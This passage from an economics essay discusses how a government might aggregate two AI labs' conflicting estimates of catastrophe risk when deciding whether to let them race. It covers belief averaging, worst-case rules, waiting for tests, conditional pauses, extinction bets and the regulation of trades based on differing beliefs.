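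Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in a market when their test gives no answer. That default may be sensible for share trading, but in an AI race it lets the confident lab go ahead, which settles the dispute in that lab's favour.

### Averaging, precaution and keeping options open

A government could average the labs' probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give an argument for averaging in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They require society to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice involves beliefs that everyone shares, so society need not follow agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs (spurious unanimity). Society can then use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values.

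With equal weights, the average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, so by this method the labs shouldn't race. The confident lab would need more than 85% of the weight to reverse the decision. But there is no neutral way to choose the weights, and either side could gain influence by bringing in more people who agree with it.

An average of people's estimates can also be badly wrong when they have private information, as Mongin shows with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but an observer who hears both answers knows that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging two labs'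 risk estimates could go wrong in the same way if each lab knew that a different safeguard had failed and assumed that the other safeguard still worked.

A geometric average avoids some of these errors. It multiplies the probabilities together, takes a root and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one person knows that horse 1 lost and another knows that horse 2 lost, a geometric average correctly leaves only horse 3, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explains in a similar case. But a single lab that puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly zero would also reduce the group's estimate to zero. The choice of formula can also decide the policy. The geometric average of 1% and 20% is about 4.8%, while the ordinary average is 10.5%. If racing raised the prize to 140 instead of 120, it would be worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe was below 7.4%,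 so it would be worthwhile under the geometric average but not the ordinary one.

It is better to share evidence before averaging beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) observes that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply a restricted unanimity rule could already pool their private information. If the parties still disagree after sharing because their priors differ, the average of their beliefs leaves out nothing they know, though it may still be inaccurate.

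A government that averages beliefs will also sometimes overrule everyone. In the first race, both labs wanted to compete, but any average of their beliefs favours the split. Economists have known since 1979 that this problem is hard to avoid. If society has to follow every unanimous preference and also have consistent probabilities and values of its own, differing beliefs lead to a dictatorship, in which one member's views decide. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that respecting unanimity without ignoring someone remains difficult even if society judges in a much more flexible way.

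A more cautious government could keep the whole range of estimates. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that uses a set of probabilities, each of which is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. If the government judged each option by its worst result within that range, it would value the race at 16 and choose the split.

This rule lets the most worried party decide. If a third party joined with an estimate of 50%, the government would use 50%, so anyone who wanted to stop a project could exaggerate the risk. It may also be unclear which option is the cautious one. If the confident lab thinks that holding back would let a dictatorship build AI first, holding back has a terrible worst case too. People who accept the same range of probabilities can also agree for incompatible reasons, because those who want different things may each judge by a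 different probability within the range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who accept the same set of beliefs and still reach a spurious agreement.

Keeping options open needs less agreement. Suppose the labs can wait for a test that reveals for certain whether racing would cause a catastrophe. They would race if it was safe and split the prize if it wasn't. By the confident lab's belief, this plan is worth

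0.99 × 120 + 0.01 × 100 = 119.8,

before subtracting the cost of waiting. Racing immediately is worth 114.8, so waiting is better if it costs less than 5. By the worried lab's belief, the plan is worth 116, compared with 100 for splitting the prize now, so waiting is better if it costs less than 16. At any cost below 5, the labs can agree to wait although they disagree about the danger.

The labs' agreement may end once the test is done. If the test detects a real danger only half the time, a pass lowers the confident lab's estimate to about 0.5% and the worried lab's to about 11%. These are still on opposite sides of 3.8%, so the labs would have the same argument after the delay. A lab that stops may also lose its staff or its lead for good, and the confident lab will consider this a much larger loss than the worried lab does.

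### Conditional promises and bets

The tests help more with comparing designs than with settling the whole dispute. This table applies them to some arrangements from earlier examples, with the parties' welfare weighted equally.

| Arrangement | Belief-neutral test | No-betting test | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause after an evaluator's finding, costing each party 4, with a payment of 0.2 to the confident party | No answer | Passes | Fails |
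| The same pause at a cost of 2 each, with no payment | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A bet on extinction, purely for money | No gain or loss | Fails | Fails |
| A contract on the finding that pays for urgent safety work | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the first arrangement, the worried party put the chance of the finding at 60% and the confident party put it at 10%. The conditional pause passes the no-betting test because it benefits both parties by the worried party's beliefs. It fails the unanimity test because, by the confident party's beliefs, the worried party gives up 0.2 for a pause that will probably harm it slightly. The belief-neutral test is inconclusive because the total gain is 10.8 by the worried party's beliefs and −0.25 by the confident party's.

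If each party lost only 2 from the pause, the confident party would also think it worthwhile after the finding, because it would expect the pause to prevent a loss of 2.75. Both parties would benefit under either party's beliefs, and the arrangement would pass all three tests. A designer can therefore achieve more by reducing the losses from a pause than by compensating the party that doesn't want it.

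A bet on extinction like Caplan's only moves money between the two sides, so judged by any single belief, one side's expected gain equals the other's expected loss. If the bet also incurred legal fees, it would be wasteful by every belief. But Colbourn plans to give his money to a campaign against AI development. By his beliefs the campaign might save everyone, and by Grilo's it would have almost no effect on human survival, so the belief-neutral test may be inconclusive, as with the poisoned pillow.

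The contract on the evaluator's finding, which costs $35 and pays $100, is different because it can work as insurance. Suppose that after the finding each dollar is worth three to the worried party. Both parties would then gain if they put the chance of the finding between 12% and 35%. The contract therefore passes the no-betting test, although neither party's estimate lies in that range. It also passes the belief-neutral test, because it moves money to where it does more good.

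Critch's rule for a joint research centre does less well on the belief-neutral test. Both parties preferred its division of computing power, which gave 80 units to the better predictor and 20 to the other, over an equal split. But each party valued every doubling of its share equally. Compared with 50 units each, the better predictor gains about 0.7 doublings and the other loses about 1.3, whichever party predicts better. The rule is efficient only if each party judges it by its own beliefs, so a planner using the belief-neutral test would choose the equal split.

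### Letting people act on their own beliefs

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) sees no good reason to stop two adults from betting if they know they are doing so only because they disagree, and nobody else is harmed. He also doubts that a regulator can respect people's tastes but not their beliefs, because the two are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. Regulators would have similar trouble distinguishing speculation from insurance or from trades based on research.

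Gilboa and colleagues, like the defenders of common priors, argue that a probability, unlike a taste, can be wrong. They add that people ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes. This is a good reason to treat beliefs differently from tastes in principle, but it doesn't make beliefs easier to observe.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, offer a more formal defence. They suggest three rules for a consistent regulator:

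- Approve any trade that benefits people who share the same beliefs.
- If several such trades are acceptable separately, approve them together.
- If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, approve either of them alone.

They prove that only a regulator who approves every voluntary trade can follow all three rules. Suppose Ann and Bill want to bet on the price of oil because they disagree about it. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and wants to insure against a low price, while Djal shares Bill's and wants to insure against a high one. The regulator should let Ann insure Cai and Bill insure Djal, and should approve the two trades together. The combined result is the same as if Ann had bet with Bill, and Cai and Djal had insured each other. By the last rule, the regulator must then approve the bet between Ann and Bill on its own.

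A regulator could reasonably reject that last step. In the combined trade, Ann and Bill take on risk that Cai and Djal want to get rid of. Without Cai and Djal, Ann and Bill take on the same risk but protect nobody. The proof still shows that a regulator who blocks bets has to look at who needs insurance as well as who disagrees with whom.

Duffie explicitly leaves harm to third parties out of his argument, so it covers Caplan and Yudkowsky, who staked their own money, but not two labs whose race could kill people who never agreed to take part. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for respecting people's beliefs fails for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds, and the same reasoning seems to apply to institutions that take risks with other people's lives. A government can answer that voters chose it knowing its views on AI, which is a better claim than any lab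 has, but people in other countries had no vote.
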